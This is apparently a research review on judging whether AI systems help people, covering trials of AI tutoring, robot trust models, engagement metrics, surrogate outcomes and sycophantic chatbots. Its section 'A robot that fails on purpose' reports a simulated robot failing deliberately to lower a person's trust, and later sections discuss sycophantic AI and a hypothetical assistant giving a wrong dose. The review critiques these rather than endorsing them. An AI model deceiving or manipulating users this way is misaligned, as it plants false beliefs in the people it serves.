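In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how much students' performance on assisted work can differ from their performance on later unaided work. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised it, and then they took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled a practice problem.

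The researchers randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was meant to give hints without giving away the answer. Its instructions included teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes.

The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports scores from 0 to 1. The figures for the two AI groups below add the estimated effect of each tool to the average of the group without AI:

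| | Practice | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. A system that inferred knowledge from practice scores would have put both groups well ahead of the students without AI, although the GPT Base group had learned less and the GPT Tutor group about the same. Asking the students wouldn't have corrected this error, because those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

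Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students relied on GPT Base for answers, rather than that its mistakes misled them. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?", the most common message from students. But most of its mistakes were errors of logic, and students did not do clearly worse on exam problems when GPT Base was more prone to such errors on the matching practice problem. The results for GPT Tutor also fit this explanation, although the two tools differed in accuracy as well as in how readily they gave answers.

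Other studies have found similar harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people did better at mathematics and reading while they had AI help, but were less persistent and less successful when they next worked alone. The paper also analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, and finds that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them after ChatGPT appeared. Those students were not assigned to use AI, so the analysis relies on differences in how easily AI could do the problems and whether anyone was supervising.

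Several trials have also shown gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI improved from 30.6% to 56.3% on a test after a learning session, and access to AI during the session added another 7.2 percentage points. The benefit was still there a week later. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which might have inflated their scores that day. They did not rate their knowledge any higher, so a developer who relied on self-ratings would again have missed the effect.

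*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials of Medly, an AI tutor, with pupils studying for GCSE science, which English pupils usually take at 16. Those assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks on a later test, compared with 11.39 for those who revised as usual, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the pupils never took that test, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%). If weaker pupils were more likely to drop out, the comparison group's average would be too high and the true effect larger, while the true effect would be smaller if stronger pupils were more likely to drop out.

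*StudentBench* (2026), with 2,383 students, made a tougher comparison, between AI and human tutors. It found that they produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, where "equivalent" means within a quarter of a standard deviation. The harm from GPT Base was smaller than that margin, at about a fifth of a standard deviation in exam scores (0.054 / 0.277 ≈ 0.19), so AI and human tutoring could still differ by an amount that a school would care about.

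The design of the tool probably explains some of the disagreement. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a randomised trial in undergraduate physics in which an AI tutor with built-in teaching guidance and structured content produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo and colleagues (2025) also gave GPT-4 special instructions, in this case for running interactive English homework in four high-school classes. The students who used it were more satisfied than those with ordinary homework and learned at least as much, and one group learned significantly more.

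A correct answer given while the AI is available can't show the effect in either direction. The clinic's assistant would learn more by asking a new question the next day, without its explanation on the screen.

### What a teammate believes about a situation

Someone can have all the necessary skills and still be wrong about what is going on around them. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) studied this with a video game in which a person and a robot cook soup together, each seeing only part of the kitchen. The robot tracks what it has seen, works out which of those things were also in the person's view, and assumes the person believes them. If the person puts down a plate out of the robot's sight, the robot can wrongly believe the person is still holding it and assume the person believes this too. The game paused every 30 seconds for the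 person to answer multiple-choice questions, such as how many more soups the team could make. Whether the robot used handwritten rules or GPT-4, its estimates matched the 30 players' answers no more than about 75% of the time. Restricting the robot's view made no significant difference, and even a robot that could see the whole kitchen averaged only 55% to 75%. Most of the error therefore probably came from the players, who didn't always notice, understand or remember what was in front of them.

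## How can a machine infer a person's trust and plan around it?

A robot that works with people has to estimate how far they trust it as well as what they believe, because people stop robots they don't trust. The trust-POMDP of Chen and colleagues makes this estimate for the table-clearing robot arm described earlier. The full task has three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, and the team scores these points for each object:

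| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stays put, robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person stays put, robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the main experiments the robot never failed, but the participants didn't know that. The team always lost points when a participant stepped in, and it lost the most at the glass, where people were most nervous.

### How the robot estimates trust

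The model treats trust as one hidden number, θ, which runs from 1 to 7 like the scores on Muir's questionnaire. After each object, the outcome e shifts it:

θₜ₊₁ ~ N(αₑθₜ + βₑ, σₑ)

The new level of trust follows a bell curve with mean αₑθₜ + βₑ and standard deviation σₑ. Each kind of outcome, such as a success with the can or an intervention at the glass, has its own α, β and σ.

Suppose, using invented values, that α is 0.8 and β is 1.4 after a success, and that they are 0.6 and 0.8 after a failure. On average, a success then raises trust from 3 to 3.8, but from 6 only to 6.2. A failure lowers it from 3 to 2.6, and from 6 to 4.4. Chen and colleagues found this general pattern in their data. Failures lowered trust most when it was high, and successes raised it most when it was low. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

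The second part of the model connects trust to behaviour. A person with trust θ gives the robot a chance bⱼ of succeeding with object j, and this determines how likely they are to stay put:

bⱼ = sigmoid(γⱼθ + ηⱼ)

P(stays put) = sigmoid(bⱼrₛ + (1 − bⱼ)r_f)

Here rₛ and r_f are the points for a success and a failure with that object, and the researchers estimate γⱼ and ηⱼ from data. The chance that the person steps in is 1 minus the chance of staying put.

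For example, someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding with the glass expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points from staying put, and does so with probability 0.86. Someone who thinks it has a 50% chance expects to lose 3 points, and stays put with probability 0.05. If both kinds of people are equally common and the person stays put and lets the robot take the glass, the robot's belief that she is the confident kind rises from 0.50 to 0.95. The robot learns less about her trust when misplaced trust would lose fewer points. With a bottle, the two probabilities are 0.71 and 0.62, so the belief would rise only to 0.53.

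The equation also overestimates how often people step in when the robot handles a bottle. It predicts that even someone certain the robot will succeed would step in 27% of the time, but participants generally left the bottles to the robot even when their trust was low.

The researchers estimated the unknown numbers using data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues had collected usable data from 76 people whose robot always succeeded for an earlier paper, *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018). They later added a session in which the robot often failed.

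### Did tracking trust help?

Chen and colleagues compared their trust-POMDP robot with a "myopic" one that ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass, followed by the can and then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles, where people had little reason to interfere, and left the glass until last. Neither robot had access to the questionnaire answers, which the researchers collected only as a check.

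The trust-POMDP teams scored significantly more points, both among 201 people online (p = 0.006) and among 20 people with a real robot (p = 0.004). Online, people intervened 31% less often at the glass and 54% less often at the can. With the real robot, they intervened 71% less often at the glass and never at the can, though each group had only ten people.

These results are good evidence that the order of the objects matters, but much weaker evidence that a robot needs to estimate each person's trust. Neither experiment tested that need directly, because neither included a robot that always took the bottles first without estimating trust. Such a robot might well have scored as highly, since a robot that never fails has little reason to treat people differently.

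The model's fit is also inconclusive. Chen and colleagues fitted a trust-free version too, in which a person's estimate of the robot's chances never changes. The log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when a model makes the observed behaviour more probable, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. But the trust-based version uses two parameters per object instead of one, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit. A common correction, the Akaike information criterion, deducts one point of log-likelihood for each parameter, so three extra parameters would cancel almost all of the 3.03-point improvement. This is only a rough check, because Chen and colleagues used Bayesian estimation. They attribute the low values for both models to large differences between people.

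Average reported trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones. People resisted the myopic robot more at the start, but when they let it move the glass, their trust rose sharply. The trust-POMDP robot could score higher without winning more trust on average, because it reached for the glass after a run of successes rather than before one.

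### A robot that fails on purpose

Chen and colleagues then asked what the robot should do if it would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try is now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the person should step in. In a first simulation, the robot reached for the glass straight away, at the point when people are most likely to stop it.

In a second simulation, the robot could fail deliberately with any object, and a bottle earned 0.3 points instead of 1. The computed policy starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person lets the robot take it, their trust is probably high, so the robot fails at the bottles on purpose and then reaches for the glass. By then the person trusts it less and will probably step in. If the person steps in at the can, the robot skips the deliberate failures.

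This behaviour follows from the rewards; nobody programmed it directly. The smaller reward for bottles makes it much easier to justify. Failing at all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot (0.9 / 7.8). At the original reward, the robot would give up as much as 3 points, and that likelihood would have to drop by about 38 percentage points.

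Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that tried to maximise trust. The trust-maximising robot went for the glass first, partly because an early failure does less damage when there is less trust to lose. The difference in scores is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with simulated people that only means there were enough runs to detect it. Chen and colleagues did not test the staged failures on real people, who might respond quite differently than the equations predict. The simulation does support the more modest claim that a robot that tries to maximise trust can do worse than one that tries to complete the task.

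Whether a robot should fail on purpose is a separate question. The arguments in favour are that dropping a few bottles does less harm than breaking a glass, and that this robot arm could not talk. It also had to pick up every object unless the person intervened, so it could not leave the glass alone.

But the person ends up with a false belief about the robot, which is good with bottles and bad with glasses. After the staged failures, they estimate its chances with the glass more accurately but its chances with the bottles less accurately. The policy looks like calibration partly because the model has only one number for trust, a limitation Chen and colleagues list. Someone who discovered that the robot had failed deliberately would also have a good reason to doubt its purpose, a part of trust that the model leaves out.

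The method is even harder to defend when the system can talk. Suppose the clinic's assistant is reliable about doses but not about which medicines are dangerous together. It could give the patient a wrong dose to make her more careful, but she might take it. Telling her to ask the pharmacist about combinations would be safer, and would lower her trust only where it is too high.

Information can lower trust. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a language model's replies. On a seven-point scale, the 238 people who used it rated the AI's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among 250 people without it. Their intention to rely on the AI was also lower, at 3.23 compared with 4.24. A drop in trust like this could be too large or too small for the advice in question, but people can examine the reasons for it.

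### Asking for help

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a robot that collects objects from simulated grocery shelves and can ask for help. A person watches and can interrupt. The team gets 3 points when the robot succeeds by itself, loses 4 when it fails, gets 1 when it asks the person to take over, and gets nothing when the person interrupts.

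One study estimated people's trust in a robot with an input-output hidden Markov model. In the model, a person moves between hidden states of high and low trust, with probabilities that depend on what the robot did, how hard the task was and how it went. Each state has its own probabilities for the person's behaviour. In data from 33 people, trust made little difference to how people behaved on easy tasks. On hard ones, where an obstacle was in the way, people left the robot alone 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low.

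The robot succeeds at 75% of hard tasks, so an attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points if nobody interrupts. Allowing for interruptions, it is worth 1.175 points when trust is high and 0.5375 when trust is low. If b is the belief that trust is high, attempting a hard task beats asking for help when

1.175b + 0.5375(1 − b) > 1, or b > 0.73

This calculation covers only the current task. Mangalindan and colleagues also got a threshold of about 0.73 when they solved the full POMDP, which accounts for how each action changes future trust. So the robot needed an estimate of present trust, but planning to change that trust hardly affected its actions.

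They had hoped that asking for help might itself repair trust. They estimate that asking moves a person from low to high trust on hard tasks with probability 0.13, but the standard error is 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero. A success on a hard task seems to work much better (0.64, with a standard error of 0.27), while successes on easy tasks had no effect on people whose trust was low.

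In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). This gap is surprisingly large. Based on the first experiment, attempting a hard task is worth 1.02 points on average across all levels of trust, and 1.175 points when trust is high. Even if the trust-aware robot had kept everyone's trust high, it should have gained only about 3 points over 20 hard tasks (20 × (1.175 − 1.02)). The rest of the gap may be due to luck in the robot's successes, or to people interrupting more often than those in the first experiment.

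Mangalindan and colleagues also checked whether their model's hidden state represents trust by comparing it with people's trust ratings from 0 to 10. The estimated probability of high trust rose with the ratings. Their fitted curve gives a probability of 0.46 for a rating of 3, 0.81 for 5 and 0.88 for 10, so the model can pick out people with fairly low trust but barely distinguishes moderate trust from complete trust. This suggests a looser relationship than the researchers describe when they call the two isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure.

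### Showing people more, or reading their bodies

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, added workload as a second hidden state alongside trust, because information that helps people judge a system also takes effort to read. In their online game, a robot scouts buildings for gunmen and recommends light or heavy armour. Searching a building takes the player 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but a player who meets gunmen in light armour loses another 20 seconds. The system infers trust from whether players follow the recommendation, and workload from how long they take to decide. It then chooses whether to show them the recommendation alone, add a sensor reading, or add both the reading and seven thermal images.

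In the model fitted to 196 players, people with high trust follow the recommendation 98% of the time and people with low trust reject it over 99% of the time, so "trust" means little more than compliance. This is a problem because heavy armour can be the better choice even when the robot recommends light. The robot is right 70% of the time and half the buildings contain gunmen, so after a recommendation of light armour there is still a 30% chance of meeting them. Wearing light armour then takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, and heavy armour takes 7. A player who knew this and saw no images would always wear heavy armour. The model would classify her as trusting the robot whenever it recommends heavy armour and distrusting it whenever it recommends light.

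The thermal images were usually the most likely of the three displays to move people from high to low trust, because people could see when the robot was wrong. The images can therefore lower trust as a staged failure would, without deceiving anyone. But they slowed people down. In tests with 100 and then 97 people, the policies that adjusted the display fell between always showing everything and showing only the recommendation, in both decision quality and speed, so designers could use them to trade one for the other. Akash and colleagues assumed that trust and workload don't affect each other, which they acknowledge may be wrong.

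Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose inferring trust from bodily signals. Their system would estimate workload, stress and emotion from brain activity, heartbeat, gaze and facial expression, then convert these estimates into a level of trust using hand-written rules. One rule assigns low trust whenever workload is high or emotion is negative, so a firefighter frightened by the fire would count as distrusting the AI even if she was gladly following its directions. The rules are easier to read and criticise than a neural network, but Fernando and colleagues have not tested the framework on people. Its stated aim is also to increase trust, which would be wrong for a system that makes many mistakes.

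### Trust in language-model assistants

Recent experiments have studied AI advisers instead of robots. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked members of the public to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 questions, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

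The assistant could reduce both kinds of mistake by adapting to the ratings. When trust was below 5, it gave reasons for its answer, and when trust was above 8, it gave reasons the answer might be wrong. Most of the experiments used a simulated adviser, but the approach also worked with Llama 3.1, a real language model, in a test with 30 people per group. At moments of very low or very high trust, the accuracy of people's final decisions rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

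Giving the same explanations all the time worked less well and sometimes made decisions worse. This fits the research summarised in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), in which explanations sometimes failed to help or even increased over-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a deceptive message claiming that the AI was thinking when it was not, which did not help people with low trust. An honest ten-second pause before people could answer reduced over-reliance among those with high trust.

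All this depended on users rating their trust after every question, which few would tolerate in ordinary use. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate the ratings from the record of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right, the best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with new users' ratings, which accounts for about a quarter of the variance. None of the methods had an F1 score above 0.5 (1 is perfect) for detecting very low or very high trust. So the adaptive explanations work when users report their trust, but there is much less reason to think they would work when the system has to estimate it. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

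People also need to find out when the AI is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser. The researchers controlled how accurate the adviser was in the first four conversations, then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on consistently accurate language models 67% of the time and on consistently wrong ones 21% of the time.

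Without that feedback, people did not adjust. The consistently wrong model still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate one 38%. A separate group of students had averaged only 47% on the questions when choosing between two answers, so participants had little chance of catching the errors themselves. They might do better on subjects they know well.

Reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants relied on language models more than on human advisers (83% against 65%). An assistant that starts by assuming new users are wary, as some of Chen and colleagues' participants were about the wine glass, may therefore underestimate their trust.

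The lack of feedback is also a problem for the trust-POMDP, because its update needs an outcome that the person has seen. Everyone at the table can see a glass break, but the patient may never learn that an answer about her medicine was wrong. Her trust would then change based on what she thinks happened, which the assistant would also have to infer.

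## Can behaviour and surveys show whether people are better off?

Even a record of every tap a person makes in an app may not show whether she was glad to have used it. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021) that people reply to posts that make them angry, click on things to find out what they are, and watch addictive videos because they are tempted. Yet recommendation systems usually score an item by adding up its clicks, likes and replies, and someone chooses how much each counts.

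Milli and colleagues replaced the weights with a latent-variable model and fitted it to data from millions of Twitter users. They treated whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and the user's behaviours as indicators of it.

### One button that anchors the rest

Twitter used machine learning to choose some of its notifications, such as alerts that several accounts had liked a tweet. A user could click the notification in the app or open it from the phone's home screen, and then reply, retweet, mark the tweet as a favourite or keep looking at it. In the app, they could also press "See less often".

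Milli and colleagues used that button as an anchor, meaning an indicator whose relation to the hidden state the designer claims to know. They assumed that nobody ever presses it on a notification they value. They then drew a network of arrows to show which things directly affect which, with arrows from value to nearly every behaviour. The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user has done, the chance of pressing the button is different for valued and unvalued notifications.
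- No arrows lead out of the button, so pressing it doesn't affect any other behaviour in the model.
- Once someone has pressed the button, the other things that affect pressing it carry no further information about value. This follows automatically if nobody presses it on a valued notification.

Let A be the button, V the hidden value and b any pattern of the other behaviours B. Then

P(A = a, B = b) = P(A = a | B = b, V = 1) × P(B = b, V = 1) + P(A = a | B = b, V = 0) × P(B = b, V = 0)

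Twitter's logs give the left side. If the designer also knows how often users press the button on valued and on unvalued notifications, only two unknowns remain: how often pattern b occurs with a valued notification and how often it occurs with an unvalued one. There are two equations for them, one for presses (a = 1) and one for non-presses (a = 0), and they have a single solution because of the first assumption.

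Suppose, for example, that users value half of all notifications and press the button on 5% of them, but never on one they value. They therefore press it on 10% of the notifications they don't value. If 1,000 notifications that users clicked on received 35 presses, users didn't value about 350 of them (35 / 0.10), so the probability that a user values a notification they clicked on is 0.65.

This calculation fails if clicking on a notification makes people more likely to press the button for some other reason. With 200 presses instead of 35, the calculation would give 2,000 unvalued notifications out of 1,000, and the probability that a notification was valued would be −1.

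Something similar happened with the Twitter data. Milli and colleagues first tried naive Bayes, which assumes that behaviours are independent once value is fixed. It gave negative probabilities for eight of the 13 behaviours, and they replaced those probabilities with zeros. The estimate for a click was −1.19, which implies that users pressed the button about 4.4 times as often after clicking as they did overall.

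Their next model recognised that users must click or open a notification before they can reply to the tweet. The full model also had arrows from clicking and opening to the button. These are some of the estimated probabilities that a user valued a notification, given one behaviour:

| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | Without the two arrows | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
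| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quoting the tweet | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Milli and colleagues expected every behaviour except opting out of notifications to raise the probability from its starting value of 0.5. Without the two arrows, eight of those 12 behaviours lowered it. This seems to have happened because people often looked at a tweet before deciding that they wanted fewer like it, so looking counted as evidence of dislike in the model. With the arrows added, all 12 raised the probability.

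Unlike fixed weights, the full model could also account for how the user came to be in the app. Spending a long time there was strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user in (0.91), but not if the user was already in the app when they clicked (0.64).

These results look sensible, but that is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Milli and colleagues added the arrows after seeing that the earlier estimates did not look sensible. They also set several numbers by hand, assuming that users value half of all notifications and none of those sent at random. They further assumed that random and algorithmically chosen notifications differ only in how many are valuable. They warn that this assumption can fail, since an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value.

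The assumed share of notifications that users value matters less for ranking notifications than for judging whether users are well served. If users valued only a fifth of notifications in the invented example, the probability that a user valued a notification they clicked would be 0.44 instead of 0.65. The estimates for other behaviours would also fall, but the behaviours would stay in the same order.

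Of the five kinds of validity evidence in the testing *Standards*, Milli and colleagues examined only internal structure. They recommend checking the estimates against a survey of what users valued, but did not do so themselves. That check might well have exposed problems. All three models give a probability of 1 that a user who quotes a tweet values it, apparently because nobody in the three days of data both quoted a tweet and pressed the button. But people also quote tweets to mock them. The probability for replies is 0.93, although some replies are angry.

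The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. Milli and colleagues decided against favourites as an anchor because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" is a clearer signal, but someone who regrets watching videos until 3 a.m. may never press it.

### Asking people what they want

One alternative is to ask users. In a later audit, Milli and other colleagues compared tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking amplified emotional and hostile political content, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

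The Knight-Georgetown Institute's policy brief *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends relying on preferences that people have thought about. It describes the settings that users choose for themselves as the most robust evidence. But only a fraction of users ever change these settings, so platforms may have to survey a sample of people and predict everyone else's answers. The brief also suggests using outside surveys of regret and loss of self-control to check whether a platform is failing its users.

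A survey can still measure the wrong thing. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which Meta researchers asked people, right after recommending a video to them on a large social media platform, how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and asked separate samples whether a video matched their interests or was worth their time.

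Bakhshi and colleagues validated the question more carefully than most companies probably would. They interviewed eight people about how they understood it, and adjusted the survey data for differences between people who answered and people who didn't. The answers correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest. Using the answers also raised the accuracy of predictions about who would watch videos on the platform the next day from 78% to 83%.

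The researchers then trained a model to predict the answers and used it to move videos up or down in people's feeds. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about three extra sessions in every 10,000. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The fall in complaints is better evidence of benefit than the extra sessions, but it may simply reflect the model's inputs. These included signs of negative feedback, so the model could demote the kinds of videos people tend to complain about.

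The validation shows that the question measures people's intention to return, but not that returning is good for anyone. Adding people's answers about whether a video was worth their time did not improve the predictions of who came back. Bakhshi and colleagues take this as a strength of their question, because it picks up something the other surveys miss. But it also suggests that people return for reasons other than having spent their time well. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a next-day prediction and a two-week experiment cannot establish longer-term value to users.

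Return visits to an AI assistant are even harder to interpret. A patient who understands her dose has no reason to ask about it again, while a confused or anxious one may come back every evening. If a clinic judged its assistant by how often patients return, it could prefer the version that explains things badly.

### Predicting next year from this week

Most developers can't wait a year to find out whether a change to their system helped people. Medical researchers have the same problem and often use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a later outcome. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index.

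The method needs two sets of data. Suppose the clinic randomly assigns patients to two versions of its assistant and records pill counts, restatements and ratings after two weeks. It also has older records showing the same early measures and whether each patient's blood pressure was under control a year later. The clinic uses the older records to fit a formula that predicts blood pressure control from the early measures, then applies it to the patients in the experiment. The difference between the average predictions for the two versions is its estimate of the long-term effect.

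Athey and colleagues tested the idea on a job-training programme in California. Employment records from the first 18 months would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

The key assumption is surrogacy, meaning that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measures. The relation between the early measures and the outcome must also be the same in the experiment as in the older records. Using many early measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because each can capture a different way the treatment works. But researchers can't test surrogacy in the experiment until the long-term outcomes arrive.

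A surrogate can correlate with benefit and still point the wrong way. Say that the clinic's only early measure is whether patients call the conversation helpful. In the older records, 70% of those who did had their blood pressure under control a year later, compared with 50% of the others. The old assistant satisfies 60% of patients and a new one satisfies 80%, so the predicted rates of control are

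Old: 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.62

New: 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.66

Now suppose that the new assistant gets its higher ratings by telling patients not to worry about missed doses. This lowers the rate of control by 10 percentage points among satisfied and dissatisfied patients alike, to 60% and 40%:

New, in fact: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.56

The index predicts a 4-point improvement, but the new assistant leaves patients 6 points worse off. With either assistant, satisfied patients still do better than dissatisfied ones, so rechecking the correlation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

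In medicine, for example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress these heartbeats. When researchers finally tested the drugs in a large trial in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of them than on a placebo.

### Grading the answers instead of the users

Grading what an assistant writes is much faster than following the people who read it. The Flourishing AI Benchmark of Hilliard and colleagues grades answers to 1,229 questions covering VanderWeele's six domains of flourishing plus faith. Over three-quarters of the questions have a correct answer, including those on anatomy, personal finance and world religions. The rest ask for advice, and language models acting as experts score the replies against a list of criteria, such as whether the reply is actionable. Judges for other domains also score a reply if it touches on their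 domain, so financial advice that recommends talking to one's family may also be scored on relationships.

Each domain score is the geometric mean of the results for factual questions, for advice, and for advice given in reply to questions from other domains. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven domain scores. In the 2025 tests of 28 models, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100. No model reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

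The geometric mean is meant to keep strength in one domain from hiding weakness in another, but it does this less than suggested. The domain scores for o3 range from 43 for faith to 88 for finances. Their ordinary average is 73, and the geometric mean is only about 2 points lower. Leaving out faith would raise the ordinary average to 78. The choice of which domains to include in flourishing therefore affects o3's score more than the method of averaging.

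The scores for advice are also hard to trust. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered 23% of the factual health questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would achieve, yet the judges gave its health advice 88 out of 100. o3 answered 78% correctly and scored 92 for advice, only slightly higher despite its much greater medical knowledge. Perhaps the advice questions were easy, but the judges may also have been rewarding a caring and practical tone.

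The benchmark can show that a model gives bad advice, but even perfect marking wouldn't show whether users are better off. To find that out, researchers have to measure the users themselves. Good advice about sleep does nothing for someone who ignores it, and a sensible answer may be the tenth that evening for someone who has stopped calling her friends.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for 28 days. They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format and topic. The format was text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and the topic was personal, impersonal or the participant's choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time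 with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started out. People chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or a bad month may have led them to talk more. Either way, time spent would be a poor measure of how much the chatbot helped.

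Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. When Fang and colleagues compared people who had used the chatbot for the same length of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, though these advantages faded among heavy users. But the voices led people to talk for longer. If longer conversations do harm, this comparison leaves out that harm, so it doesn't show the overall effect of giving someone a voice chatbot.

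The random assignment of topics gives firmer evidence, although the effects were small and also adjusted for time. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A measure that added loneliness and dependence could easily have shown no difference.

### When a helpful conversation doesn't help

A newer trial comes closer to testing whether session ratings are a good surrogate. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,364 Americans for a three-week study. They assigned each participant to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one that took no side, a challenging one that argued back, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

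After each conversation, people who had used the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood than those who had used the neutral one. They also found the AI more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version.

Over the three weeks, however, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which, if the ratings follow a bell curve, puts the average person in the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. People did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI understood people so readily that friends and family seemed less understanding by comparison.

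This result calls for some caution because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and two of the study's main outcomes, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility, showed no significant difference. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm and removed validating language from the neutral AI's replies, so the two AIs probably differed more than two ordinary chatbots would. On the other hand, three weeks is short compared with how long people may use an assistant.

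The sycophantic AI did not change how good or bad people generally felt in their lives. If Ibrahim and colleagues had measured only mood, they would have concluded that sycophancy made no difference. They say the mood result agrees with other trials of similar length, including *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which varied how strongly an AI behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user.

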